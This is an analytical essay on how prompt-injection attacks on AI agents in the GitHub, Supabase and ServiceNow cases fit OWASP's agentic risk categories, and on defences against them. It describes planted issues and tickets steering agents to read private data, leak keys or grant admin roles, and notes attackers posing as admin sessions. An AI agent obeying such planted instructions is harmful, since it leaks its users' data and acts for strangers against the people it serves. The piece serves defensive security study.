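The reviewer also objected to a pattern in which an agent breaks a policy by combining tools it is permitted to use. The draft's example was an agent that reads a database, exports the result to a file, and emails the file outside the company. This example resembles the toxic flows in the GitHub and Supabase cases more closely than anything else in the draft. The reviewer wrote "Also 03", and a drafter agreed to remove the pattern. But the idea remains in ASI02, as Microsoft's summary of the final category shows by including "unsafe chaining" of tools.

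Excess permissions were harder to classify. The draft's leading example of tool misuse was an email summariser that could also delete and send messages. When asked whether this was just a classic permissions problem, a drafter replied that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem". The drafter still defended its place in ASI02 because the outcome also depends on how the agent uses the permissions. The final list keeps over-privileged tools under ASI02 and puts over-broad inheritance of privileges under ASI03.

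Readers of the list have therefore classified similar examples differently. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes an agent that needs to check a finance executive's meetings for the day but receives the executive's own token, so it can also read all their email and documents. Auth0, which sells identity software, puts this under ASI03. Fidelis Security describes a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds because its token grants too much access, and puts this under ASI02. In both examples a token allows more than the task requires, although the bot's token, unlike the executive's, may not belong to a person.

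An early draft of ASI03 by Carl, in *Update ASI03_Identity_and_Privilege_Abuse .md*, describes an attacker who plants an instruction early in a chain of agents. Each agent trusts what it receives and passes it on, until one with much higher privileges carries it out. Costello's attack on ServiceNow matches this description except for the higher privileges. The draft at first concentrated on securing the metadata that guides agents and on vetting third-party connectors. A reviewer asked whether third-party tools were the only source of a hijacking and recommended validating any input to the model. Carl then added a reference to "trusted" sources within the organisation, which would include a company's own ticket system.

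### The co-lead's example of a confused deputy

John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of the project, explained the categories in his January 2026 slides, *Agentic Security*. He introduces ASI03 as what happens "when an agent inherits more authority than it should have". His example is a "Developer Copilot" with a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings. During a task handover, the token leaks to a second, lower-privilege agent that coordinates the work. An attacker sends the second agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. Sotiropoulos calls the low-privilege agent the confused deputy.

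This is an unusual use of the term. In Hardy's story, Tymshare's staff had granted the compiler its license, and having legitimate authority is part of being a deputy. Nobody in Sotiropoulos's example granted the second agent the token. The usage also differs from PointGuard AI's description of the same category, in which the deputy is the high-privilege agent that trusts a weaker one.

The example combines two faults, a leaked token and an agent that obeys a stranger. If the token had not leaked and the attacker had sent the crafted request straight to the Developer Copilot, a Copilot that obeyed would have deleted the repository with a token it was supposed to have. It would then be a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and the case would look much more like Invariant's attack on GitHub. But without the leak, it would no longer be an example of inherited credentials. The example therefore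 gives little support for putting the GitHub case under ASI03. The slide's heading does support it, because the owner's token allowed more than the task required.

Several other examples in the slides also pass the test for a confused deputy, though Sotiropoulos doesn't call them that:

- For ASI01, hidden text in an email makes Microsoft's Copilot send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider.
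- For ASI02, an attacker's input makes an agent treat valid records as old, delete them, and email the affected data out of the organisation.
- For ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, a GitHub tool returns output containing suggested actions, and the agent follows them with its own authorised credentials, leaking data or deleting a repository.

In each example, an agent uses access that the attacker doesn't have. OWASP's categories therefore overlap. A single attack can enter through a third-party component, change the agent's goal, misuse a tool and exploit an inherited token.

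### Five questions about each case

What happened in an attack is easier to agree on than its category. The table applies five factual questions to the three cases and to BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), the separate ServiceNow flaw that Costello found.

| | GitHub | Supabase | ServiceNow tickets | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker steal or forge a credential to make the agent act? | No | No, although the agent then leaked keys | No | Yes, by posing as another user |
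| Was the action within the credential's scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once ServiceNow had accepted the false identity |
| Did the tools work as specified? | Yes | Yes | Yes; ServiceNow called the behaviour intended | The agent's tools did, but the identity check failed |
| Did the attacker gain authority they lacked? | Yes, to read private repositories | Yes, to read integration_tokens | Yes, to read INC0000001 | Yes, to do whatever the other user could do |
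| Was the scope wider than the task? | Yes; the task concerned only pacman | Yes; the task needed only the support tickets | Yes; the task concerned one ticket | There was no legitimate task |

In all three demonstrations, no credential was forged, the scope was sufficient and the tools worked, all of which fits tool misuse (ASI02). The attacker's gain and the excess scope, also present in all three, point towards privilege abuse (ASI03).

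The attackers in the GitHub and Supabase cases gained authority only in a limited sense. They used somebody else's authority for a few tool calls, but their own accounts' permissions did not change. The Supabase attacker also obtained keys to other services. Using those keys would be ordinary credential theft, a later step that would not require an agent.

### BodySnatcher: a forged identity

BodySnatcher exploited a failure in how ServiceNow verified users' identities. The company let outside programs message its Virtual Agent if they presented a secret, but the secret was the same on every customer's system. The platform then matched the sender to a user account by email address alone. An attacker who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore pose as that administrator without a password or a second login step. Costello used this access to make an agent create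 a new account with the admin role. In October 2025, ServiceNow fixed the flaw on most of the systems it hosts, and Costello published the details the following January.

Under the drafters' rule, BodySnatcher is an identity breach leading to tool misuse, with ASI03 as the primary label. That classification seems uncontroversial. ServiceNow could fix the flaw in the ordinary way, by properly checking who sent the message. The same fix would not have helped with Costello's two tickets, because the person who set the agent to work there really was the administrator.

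Both attacks are confused deputies under the first section's test, which compares two people's rights regardless of how the system identified them. In BodySnatcher, however, the platform's identity check had already failed, and the agent obeyed the person the platform presented as its user. In the ticket attack, the platform identified everyone correctly, but the agent still acted for the wrong person.

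The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization* may blur this difference. It groups a ServiceNow vulnerability, with a severity of at least 9.3 out of 10, with others in Anthropic's MCP, Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce. It attributes all four to agents that retrieve data under one user's permissions and show it to people who should never see it. The ServiceNow flaw may be CVE-2025-12420, which has a severity of 9.3. If so, the description fits it poorly. The description does fit the ticket attack, which has no CVE.

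### The argument for tool misuse alone

The argument for using ASI02 without ASI03 starts with OWASP's definition of ASI02, which closely matches all three cases. In each, the agent stayed within its privileges while exfiltrating data through a legitimate tool. GitHub, Postgres and ServiceNow each recognised the credential correctly and applied the right permissions to it. If nobody deceived the identity system, it seems odd to classify the attack under identity.

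Attackers usually plant instructions to make an agent do something they can't do themselves. If that alone were enough for ASI03, most damaging injections would belong there, and the category would no longer single out flaws like BodySnatcher, which need a different repair.

The worry is reasonable but overstated, because even the broad reading of ASI03 excludes some attacks. Some injections hijack an agent and misuse its tools without giving the attacker anyone's authority. If the pacman issue had only led Claude to open a pull request with a silly README, the attacker would have gained nothing, since any GitHub user can propose an edit to a public repository. That attack would be ASI01 and ASI02 but not ASI03.

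ASI02 is also rather broad. It includes an agent that deletes a customer's records because it misunderstood its own user, with no attacker involved. Adding ASI01 indicates that there was an attacker, but the silly README and the leaked salary both get that same pair of labels, even though only the salary leak gave a stranger information they weren't allowed to see.

In one version of the ServiceNow attack, an agent gave the attacker the admin role. This is strong evidence against classifying the attack as tool misuse (ASI02) alone, because the attacker kept the new permissions, and any useful definition of privilege abuse should cover that.

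### The argument for privilege abuse

People who favour ASI03 trace the problem to an earlier point, when somebody connects the agent. PointGuard AI writes of an "attribution gap". Companies built their identity systems for people, and an agent without its own identity borrows a person's. The service then can't tell the agent from the person, so nobody can give the agent fewer rights than the person has. Velida, a developer who built a health-data agent as a side project, describes a simple version in which an agent that shares an application's identity can write to any database the application can write to.

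The Supabase case illustrates the gap because the agent connected under an administrative role and the policies written for customers did not limit it.

OWASP's text offers some support for this reading. Its definition of ASI03 includes manipulating an agent's context, which a planted message does to any agent that reads it. Velida also quotes OWASP's recommendation for the category to run each session with separate permissions and memory, partly to "reduce Cross-Repository Data Exfiltration". This happened to the owner of pacman, whose salary went from a private repository to a public one.

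However, OWASP's leaders usually illustrate ASI03 with credentials that ended up in the wrong place. In the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain the category by saying that "leaked credentials" let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. By contrast, the owner of pacman deliberately gave Claude the token, which stayed where the owner had put it.

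The owner's token was also just as broad the day before the stranger filed the issue, when nobody had abused it. The abuse consisted of particular tool calls that the agent made because of what it had read. Recording only ASI03 would show that the agent had too much access, but not what went wrong.

Costello's ServiceNow attack does not support the argument. It crossed from one agent to another, but cross-agent trust exploitation, the pattern on the list, requires a weak agent and a strong one, and these two agents had the same rights.

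### The argument for both

The argument for using both labels is that they describe different aspects of one attack. ASI02 covers an agent's use of working tools for something its user did not intend. ASI03, read broadly, covers a person without the necessary rights benefiting from someone else's rights. The three demonstrations had both features, but either can occur without the other. If an agent wipes its user's files by mistake, it has misused a tool for nobody's benefit. An attacker who finds an agent's cached token and uses it directly has abused a privilege without misusing any of the agent's tools.

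A sceptic could reply that the labels are less useful if one planted ticket counts as goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse, because a security team learns little from them about where to begin. OWASP's advice for tool misuse (ASI02) and privilege abuse (ASI03) also overlaps, so a team that chose the "wrong" category would do much the same work. Descope, an identity company, quotes OWASP's recommendations: for ASI02, grant temporary credentials that expire immediately after use, and for ASI03, issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for each task.

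Overlapping remedies don't make the description inaccurate, though the sceptic is right about the practical stakes. ASI01 and ASI02 apply to all three cases on any sensible reading. ASI03 also applies if it covers an attacker borrowing a privilege as well as an agent improperly holding one. The definition permits this reading, and so does the inclusion of the confused deputy under ASI03. The version of the ServiceNow attack that granted the admin role belongs in ASI03 even on a narrow reading.

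### How OWASP classified the GitHub case

OWASP also keeps a public table of exploits and incidents involving agents, in which contributors label each entry. In autumn 2025 the labels came from an older OWASP taxonomy of threats. During an update begun on 30 September (almogbhl, 2025, *Update ASI_Agentic_Exploits_Incidents.md*), the table listed the GitHub case as "GitPublic Issue Repo Hijack". The entry carried the codes for goal manipulation (T06) and agent communication poisoning (T12), but not those for tool misuse (T02) or privilege compromise (T03). The table did not list the Supabase attack, which was by then a few months old, and AppOmni had not yet published its findings about ServiceNow.

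By May 2026 the same entry had five of the new labels. OWASP had filed it under ASI01 and ASI02, as one would expect, and also under three others:

- **ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning.** This category concerns malicious data that distorts an agent's later reasoning or tool use. The planted issue did enter Claude's context, so the label is defensible, though it would then apply to every indirect prompt injection.
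- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication.** This concerns messages between agents. Invariant's attack involved one agent and one ordinary server, so the label looks wrong. It may be a translation of the old T12.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures.** This concerns a fault that spreads across several agents. Nothing spread in the GitHub case.

ASI03 was not among the five. The launch announcement gives a "GitHub MCP exploit", presumably the same attack, as its example of ASI04, the supply-chain category. Hughes quotes the definition of ASI04 as covering third-party components that may be malicious, compromised or tampered with in transit. GitHub's server was none of these, and Invariant had stressed that its attack did not require a compromised tool. Counting the GitHub issue itself as a component would make every web page an agent reads part of its supply chain.

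OWASP's publications have thus placed the GitHub attack in six of the ten agentic categories, but not in ASI03, whose listed patterns include the confused deputy. This omission is not strong evidence against ASI03, because the table applies that category inconsistently. In another entry, instructions on a web page made Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, open pages on which the user was logged in and expose the user's private data. That attack is nearly the same as the one on GitHub, with a logged-in browser instead of a token, and its seven labels include ASI03. The entry for EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, omits ASI03, even though Sotiropoulos points out in slides that Copilot leaked the data using the victim's permissions.

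On 11 May, ppcvote (2026), in *ASI Tracker*, proposed adding three cryptocurrency cases to the table, and these show how much the labels depend on who assigns them. In one, an attacker broke into the control panel of a trading agent called AIXBT and queued two prompts that made it send away about $106,000 of cryptocurrency. ppcvote labelled the case ASI03 and ASI01, which agrees with the drafters' rule that a compromised identity comes first.

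In another case, players of a public game paid to try to talk an agent called Freysa into releasing its funds. After 481 failed attempts, a player presented the conversation as a new administrator session and led Freysa to treat its tool for approving outgoing transfers as one for incoming transfers. Freysa paid out about $47,000. The contributor labelled this ASI01 and ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. ASI02 and ASI03 would both have been reasonable, because Freysa misused a legitimate tool by mistaking its function, and the winner had pretended to be an administrator.

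### What double labels do to a count

Multiple labels cause no harm in a checklist, but they do in statistics. If someone gives each of the three 2025 demonstrations both ASI02 and ASI03, a chart by category will show three cases of tool misuse and three of privilege abuse. Both figures are correct, but they don't add up to six pieces of evidence. For any two categories A and B, the number of separate incidents is

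|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|,

which here is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3.

OWASP's table shows the effect on a slightly larger scale. Before the proposed additions, its seven oldest entries, from February to June 2025, had 25 labels between them. Within this group, ASI01 (goal hijack) and ASI02 (tool misuse) were applied to the same three incidents, GitHub, EchoLeak and Operator, so the evidence for one category is also the evidence for the other.

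One correction is to let each incident count once in total and divide it equally among its labels. An incident with *k* labels then adds 1/*k* to each category. For the seven entries, this changes the order considerably:

| Category | Number of labels | Divided count |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | 3 | 0.68 |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | 3 | 0.68 |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | 2 | 0.34 |
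| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 | 1.48 |
| ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | 1 | 1.00 |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | 4 | 0.88 |

Memory and context poisoning ranks first by number of labels but third when each incident is divided equally among its labels. Unexpected code execution rises to second under that division because its single incident has no other label. Seven entries are far too few to show which risks are common, and equal division is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that the ranking depends on how incidents are labelled and counted. Adding ASI03 to the GitHub entry, as the broad reading would require, would raise that category from two labels to three even though no new attack had occurred.

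Giving each entry multiple labels also makes it easy to find evidence for every category. Three of the seven entries (Operator, a fake agent in an agent directory, and a flaw in the agent-building tool Flowise) cover all ten categories. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2025 report on the state of agent security catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition has CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports. The evidence is better, but a category may share its incidents with other categories.

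Larger collections have the same problem. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index of more than 7,000 entries, maps each entry to both of OWASP's lists and two other frameworks, and has bar charts by category. The index is useful for finding examples of a particular weakness, but the heights of the bars depend on how many labels its compilers gave each entry as well as on how many attacks researchers and companies disclosed. OWASP describes its own quarterly summary for early 2026 as not designed to be exhaustive.

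An exploit's category also doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write in the launch announcement that their ten entries "are not theoretical risks" but what the first organisations to adopt agents have experienced. Their examples include the GitHub exploit, although it took place on a demo account.

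## Would narrower credentials have stopped the attacks?

Narrower access would have stopped all three leaks, each at a different step. A token limited to the pacman repository would have kept the GitHub agent out of the private repositories. Supabase's read-only mode would have let the agent read the secret keys but not post them in the ticket. Putting the two ServiceNow agents on separate teams would have kept the first from finding the second. But none of these controls depends on who wrote the text that prompted a request, so an attacker could still misuse whatever access remained.

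### A token for one repository

GitHub lets users create "fine-grained" tokens that cover only the repositories they choose. If the owner of pacman had given Claude a token for that repository alone, Claude might still have followed the instructions in the planted issue, but GitHub would have refused its first request for a private file, and Claude could not have published the salary. One user made this objection in the Hacker News discussion of Invariant Labs' post, adding that creating a token for a whole account is itself dangerous.

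Invariant Labs also recommends least privilege, but argues that token permissions "often impose rigid constraints that limit an agent's functionality". The user has to set the scope before knowing what the agent will need. An owner who asks about pacman in the morning and a private project in the afternoon needs either two tokens or one that covers both, and a token that covers both makes the attack possible again.

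Other people in the discussion found GitHub's settings hard to use. One imagined a user looking at 20 to 30 permissions, giving up, and creating an old-style token that covers everything and never expires. Another replied that this had happened to them. A third could not find any combination that allowed access to their own repositories but not their organisations'.

These are anecdotes, and Invariant sells an alternative to relying on tokens. The objection is right about the demonstration, since the owner's request concerned only pacman and a suitable token was available. Invariant's reply helps explain why many users wouldn't have created one.

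A token limited to one repository also leaves some attacks possible. The owner of pacman can merge a pull request, which the attacker can't do. If the token allows merging, the attacker could write an issue that persuades the agent to merge the attacker's code, and the agent would be a confused deputy within a single repository. The attack on Cline likewise began with an issue in the same repository as the agent's workflow.

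### One repository per session

Invariant's alternative is a rule in Guardrails, its product for checking tool calls while an agent runs. The published policy compares the repository named in each call with those named earlier in the session. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are two calls from a list of repository actions, the policy reports a violation when

repo(*c*₁) ≠ repo(*c*₂).

In the demonstration, Claude's first call was for the issues in pacman. Its next call was for a private repository, so the policy would have stopped it. If Claude had read a private repository first, the policy would also have stopped it from opening a pull request in pacman.

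The token can stay broad under this rule because the first call sets the limit. Claude makes that call in response to the owner's request, before reading anything by a stranger, so the attacker doesn't choose the repository. The owner can work on a different repository in the next session without creating a new token.

The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. It covers only the tools on its list, and a tool that searches a whole account without naming a repository would need a separate rule. Like the narrow token, the repository rule doesn't stop attacks within a single repository.

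### Hiding text by outsiders

The GitHub server's lockdown mode restricts what the agent reads without changing its permissions. According to GitHub's announcement, the mode hides issues, pull requests, comments and reviews by people without push access. The announcement doesn't mention the tool that lists a repository's issues, which Claude apparently used first, but GitHub's documentation for automated workflows describes the mode as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions in general.

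Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a small test in August 2026. The tester tried to open two issues in GitHub's own public repository, one written by an outsider and one by a person who presumably had push access. The server refused both with the same error because the tester's token did not allow it to look up either author's permissions. The test shows that the server withholds text when it can't check the author, but not that it can tell the two kinds of author apart. Lockdown mode seems to be meant for people working on their own repositories. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) also describes a flaw in some versions of lockdown mode, which checked authors with the first user's credentials when serving several users.

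GitHub advises turning lockdown mode off for workflows that sort issues, detect spam or draft plans from people's reports. The owner of pacman wanted similar help, and with lockdown mode on, Claude would have missed every genuine bug report from an outsider.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows offer a finer version called integrity filtering. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has vouched for it:

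| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Text by other contributors |
| None | Text by people with no history in the repository |

A team sets the lowest level its agent may read. According to GitHub, the default is "approved" for public repositories, and private ones have no automatic filter. Maintainers can let in a particular issue by labelling it, so the agent can still read useful reports from strangers. But a maintainer who labelled the pacman issue after reading only its title would also have let in the planted instructions.

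GitHub Next acknowledges that the system cannot yet prevent leaks across repositories. The system records which data is private but doesn't use that record to block anything. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, written after the GitLost disclosure, recommends combining the filter with access to the current repository only.

### Three limits on the Supabase agent

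In read-only mode, Supabase's server runs the agent's SQL as a Postgres user that can only read, and disables the other tools that make changes. General Analysis's attack needed three database operations:

1. Read the support tickets. Read-only mode allows this.
2. Read the integration_tokens table. Read-only mode allows this too.
3. Insert the keys into support_messages. Postgres refuses.

The keys would have reached the developer's editor but not the attacker's ticket. The agent would still have been a confused deputy when it read the table, and the keys could still have leaked if the developer had connected the agent to another tool, such as email.

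Project scoping, which limits the agent to one Supabase project, would have made no difference, because the tickets and the keys were in the same project. It would help a developer with several projects, since a message planted in one could not make the agent access another.

A database role bound by row-level security and limited to a customer's rights would have stopped the attack at the second step. But with the attacker's rights, the agent could have listed only the attacker's own tickets, so it could not have done the developer's task of listing the latest tickets.

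One compromise is a database role for the agent that can read every ticket but has no access to integration_tokens. This would have protected the keys, but not customers from each other. Ben, one of the two customers in the earlier example, could plant a message telling the agent to copy Ana's messages into his ticket. This would work if the role could also write. A read-only role would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't answer tickets.

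### Smaller teams of ServiceNow agents

If Costello's categorising agent had been the only agent in its team, the Orchestrator would have found none able to rewrite a ticket's description, and the attack would have failed before anything was copied into INC0000002.

AppOmni, which recommends small teams for this reason, concedes that they don't remove all the risk, because an attacker can still misuse the tools the team has. If the categorising agent could read INC0000001 by itself, it could in theory leak information through the category it chose for the attacker's ticket, though nobody has reported such an attack. With eight categories, each choice would carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, less than one letter of text.

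The record-management agent is a bigger concern because it can both read and edit tickets. If an administrator asked it directly to update INC0000002, the planted instructions could work even with no other agents on the team.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another, often with a narrower scope, that names both the user and the program acting for that user. Several proposals for AI agents extend this record to cover a chain of agents.

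Tokens that also identify the agent would improve the logs. In the Supabase case, such a token would have let an investigator separate the queries made by Cursor's agent from the developer's.

Narrower credentials can also preserve limits that would otherwise be lost when one agent passes a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the finance agent pays. If the token had carried that restriction, the payment would have failed.

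But in Costello's attack, such a token could have been correct in every detail. It would have named the administrator as the user and the record-management agent as the program, with permission to read and update incidents. It would not have named the person who wrote INC0000002, and the system that issues the token could not have added that name at the start because the agent had not yet read the ticket.

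The newer proposals mostly have the same gap. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that every agent's authority be traceable to a grant by a human. Costello's attack met that requirement, because the agent's authority came from the administrator. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to actions that everyone in its chain of delegation is allowed to take. The attacker was not in that chain, having delegated nothing, so the attacker's lack of rights would not have limited the agent.

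*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) observes that when anyone who holds a token can use it, nothing ties that use to the request that led to it. The proposed remedy, as *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) restates it, is to attach a set of permissions *C*₀ to the original request and reject any later action outside *C*₀. This works for Hardy's compiler, because *C*₀ would have contained only the customer's permissions. In Costello's attack, the request came from the administrator, so reading INC0000001 would have been within *C*₀. The rule would stop the attack only if the system also treated the planted text as a request, with its author's permissions attached.

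### The intersection rule

The first section mentioned a design rule that does this: when a model reads somebody's text, its privileges drop to that person's. Suppose an agent has read text by authors *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. The actions still open to it are

*A*ₙ = P(user) ∩ P(*w*₁) ∩ … ∩ P(*w*ₙ).

Before it reads anything, the agent can do whatever the user can. Each new author whose text it reads can only reduce its permissions. To apply the rule, a system has to store the author of every issue, database row and ticket, and look up that person's permissions. It must also exempt replies to the user, or the agent could not report what it had read.

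The rule would have stopped all three attacks at the private read:

| | Whose text the agent had read | What the text asked for | User allowed? | Author allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A stranger's issue | Read the private repositories | Yes | No |
| Supabase | A customer's message | Read integration_tokens | Yes | No |
| ServiceNow | A low-privileged user's ticket | Read INC0000001 | Yes | No |

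It would also have stopped the version of Costello's attack that granted the admin role, since the attacker could not grant roles.

However, the order of events matters. Suppose pacman's owner had asked Claude about a file containing the salary and then, in the same session, about the public issues. Claude would already have had the salary in its context when it read the planted text. The stranger is allowed to open pull requests in pacman, so a rule that checked only the type of action would let Claude publish the salary that way. To prevent this, the system must also track which data is private and where it is going.

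The set can also shrink too quickly. The Supabase developer's request returned tickets from several customers. Each customer can read only their own tickets, so after reading messages by Ana and Ben, the agent could not open either customer's tickets again.

### When an administrator's agent handles a customer's ticket

The rule is most limiting where agents would be most useful. Suppose a customer who is locked out of an account files a ticket, and an administrator tells an agent to deal with it. The administrator can reset the account but the customer cannot, so the agent has to refuse. People usually file tickets because they need something done that they can't do themselves, so a strict intersection rule would block much of a help desk's work. It might even block the harmless categorising task in Costello's test, if customers aren't allowed to set a ticket's category.

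The company can make exceptions in advance, as the shop in the first section did for refunds. Let *E* be a set of actions that it is willing to take at a customer's request. For a ticket by customer *w*, the agent may then perform the actions in

P(user) ∩ (P(*w*) ∪ *E*).

For the categorising agent, *E* could be limited to setting the category, subcategory and equipment on the current ticket. The agent could then do its job, but an attempt to read INC0000001 would still fail. For the locked account, *E* could include sending a reset link to the address already on file but not to a new address given in the ticket. Meta's support assistant lacked that restriction when it added attackers' email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts.

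Such a list is easy to write for a narrow job but much harder for one like "resolve this ticket." The agent may need to look up similar past incidents and write what it finds into the new one. If *E* allows both actions, it again permits a planted instruction to copy INC0000001 into INC0000002.

### Biba's low-water mark

The idea of lowering a program's privileges after it reads something is almost fifty years old. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use it for AI agents and trace it to a 1977 report by K. J. Biba on protecting the integrity of data. Under Biba's low-water-mark rule, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. When a program reads data with a lower level than its own, its level drops:

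new level = min(program's level, data's level).

From then on the program can change only data at or below its new level. The intersection rule does the same with sets of permissions, which can't all be ranked in a single order as levels can.

Biba's rule would not have stopped the three leaks, because it restricts what a program may change but still lets it read data at higher levels. After reading the stranger's issue, Claude could still have read the private repositories and then opened the pull request, since strangers may open pull requests too. In the other two cases, the agent wrote the stolen information into the attacker's own ticket, which the attacker was presumably allowed to edit. Biba's rule would have stopped an agent from granting the attacker the admin role. Preventing leaks requires either permission sets that include reading, as in the intersection rule, or separate labels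 for secrecy. Zhou and colleagues' system uses labels for both secrecy and integrity.

### Why capabilities don't solve the problem

Hardy's solution, the capability, stops attackers from naming files they have no right to use. Rajani and colleagues (2016) call this attack explicit designation, because the attacker hands the deputy a reference to the target. They also give examples of implicit designation, where the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

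In the simplest example, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can modify into one the attacker can't. The attacker supplies only a number and no reference, so a capability system has nothing to refuse. In another, the attacker controls a yes-or-no value, and the program writes 41 or 42 to a protected place depending on that value. The planted issue in pacman likewise only influenced how Claude used access it already had.

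Capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if trusted programs never hold a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. An agent without access to anything valuable would be safe for the same reason. But Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that restricting programs this way makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead. The system labels each value with a lower bound on the trust level of everyone who influenced it, including through decisions such as the one between 41 and 42. It blocks writing a value to any place that requires more trust than the label shows. They prove that full tracking stops every confused-deputy attack in their small formal language, except in code whose owner has chosen to exempt it. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) notes that this guarantee applies only to that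 language. The guarantee also covers only writing. Their model lets a program read through any reference it holds, so the proof would not directly cover the theft of a salary or a key.

Language models make provenance hard to track because anything in the context may influence the next output. A cautious system has to treat every later tool call as influenced by every author the agent has read, which means applying the intersection rule again, with the same drawbacks.

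### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids some of this cost by having the agent decide what to do before it reads any untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program that calls them.
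2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the tools' results in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, handles jobs such as summarising untrusted text.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check where the data in the call came from and whether a policy allows it to go there.

CaMeL suits the Supabase request well. To list the latest support tickets, the planning model writes a program that runs one query and returns the result. That result includes the attacker's message, but the message can't add a step to read integration_tokens, so the attack fails and the developer still gets the list.

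The GitHub request is harder to handle. The owner asked Claude to address the issues, but the planning model would have to write its program without reading them. It could safely fetch and summarise the issues, but it could hardly plan a fix for a bug it hadn't read about.

The protection may not hold when agents work together, as they did in the ServiceNow case. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the coordinating agent's request to the agent that sends messages included the summary and, with it, the planted instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

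Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Costello's attack may have worked differently, since the planted text had to take over the first agent before that agent sought help. CaMeL would probably have prevented that takeover, but it would not have protected a ServiceNow agent that routinely included ticket text in its instructions to another agent.

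The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data in each request between agents, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

### How much work the agents still complete

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points across all the models but by less than one point for the strongest two. Stronger models therefore seem to cope better with planning in advance.

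Those tests left CaMeL's data policies off. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the policies are expensive too. They compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, which has an agent write programs in the language Haskell and checks them before they run. ELBA doesn't require the whole plan in advance. An agent can read untrusted text and then continue to use tools, but only those that the source of the text is trusted enough to influence. Four models attempted 21 ordinary tasks in a simulated Slack workspace:

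| System | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |
| ELBA | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |

With so few tasks, the difference between the two systems is uncertain for some models. But it also appeared in larger tests, in which each model faced 105 combinations of a task and an attack. With policies on, ELBA completed 40 to 52 of the tasks and CaMeL completed 22 to 30.

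Every model resisted all the planted instructions in those tests, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case by forcing any part of ELBA that read a planted instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. However, ELBA completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks with policies, compared with 67% to 76% without them.

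Part of the loss comes from cautiously assuming that everything an agent has read influenced everything it does next. *Sightline* (2026) calls the resulting excess warnings "label creep" and tries to estimate which inputs actually affected a given tool call. It removed more of the excess than any of seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%, and no attack in the tests got past the integrity policy. But it kept the labels for almost all, rather than all, of the inputs behind attacks, and an attacker whose influence the estimate missed would regain the user's full permissions.

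## Would a better-trained model, a filter or human approval have stopped the attacks?

Narrower access limits what an agent can do after it obeys a planted instruction. Developers can also train the model to ignore such instructions, filter what the agent reads and does, or ask a person to approve each action. Any of these might have stopped the three attacks, and the best current models would probably ignore most messages as crude as the one in the pacman issue. But all three defences fail some of the time, and an attacker can often try again.

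### How often current models obey

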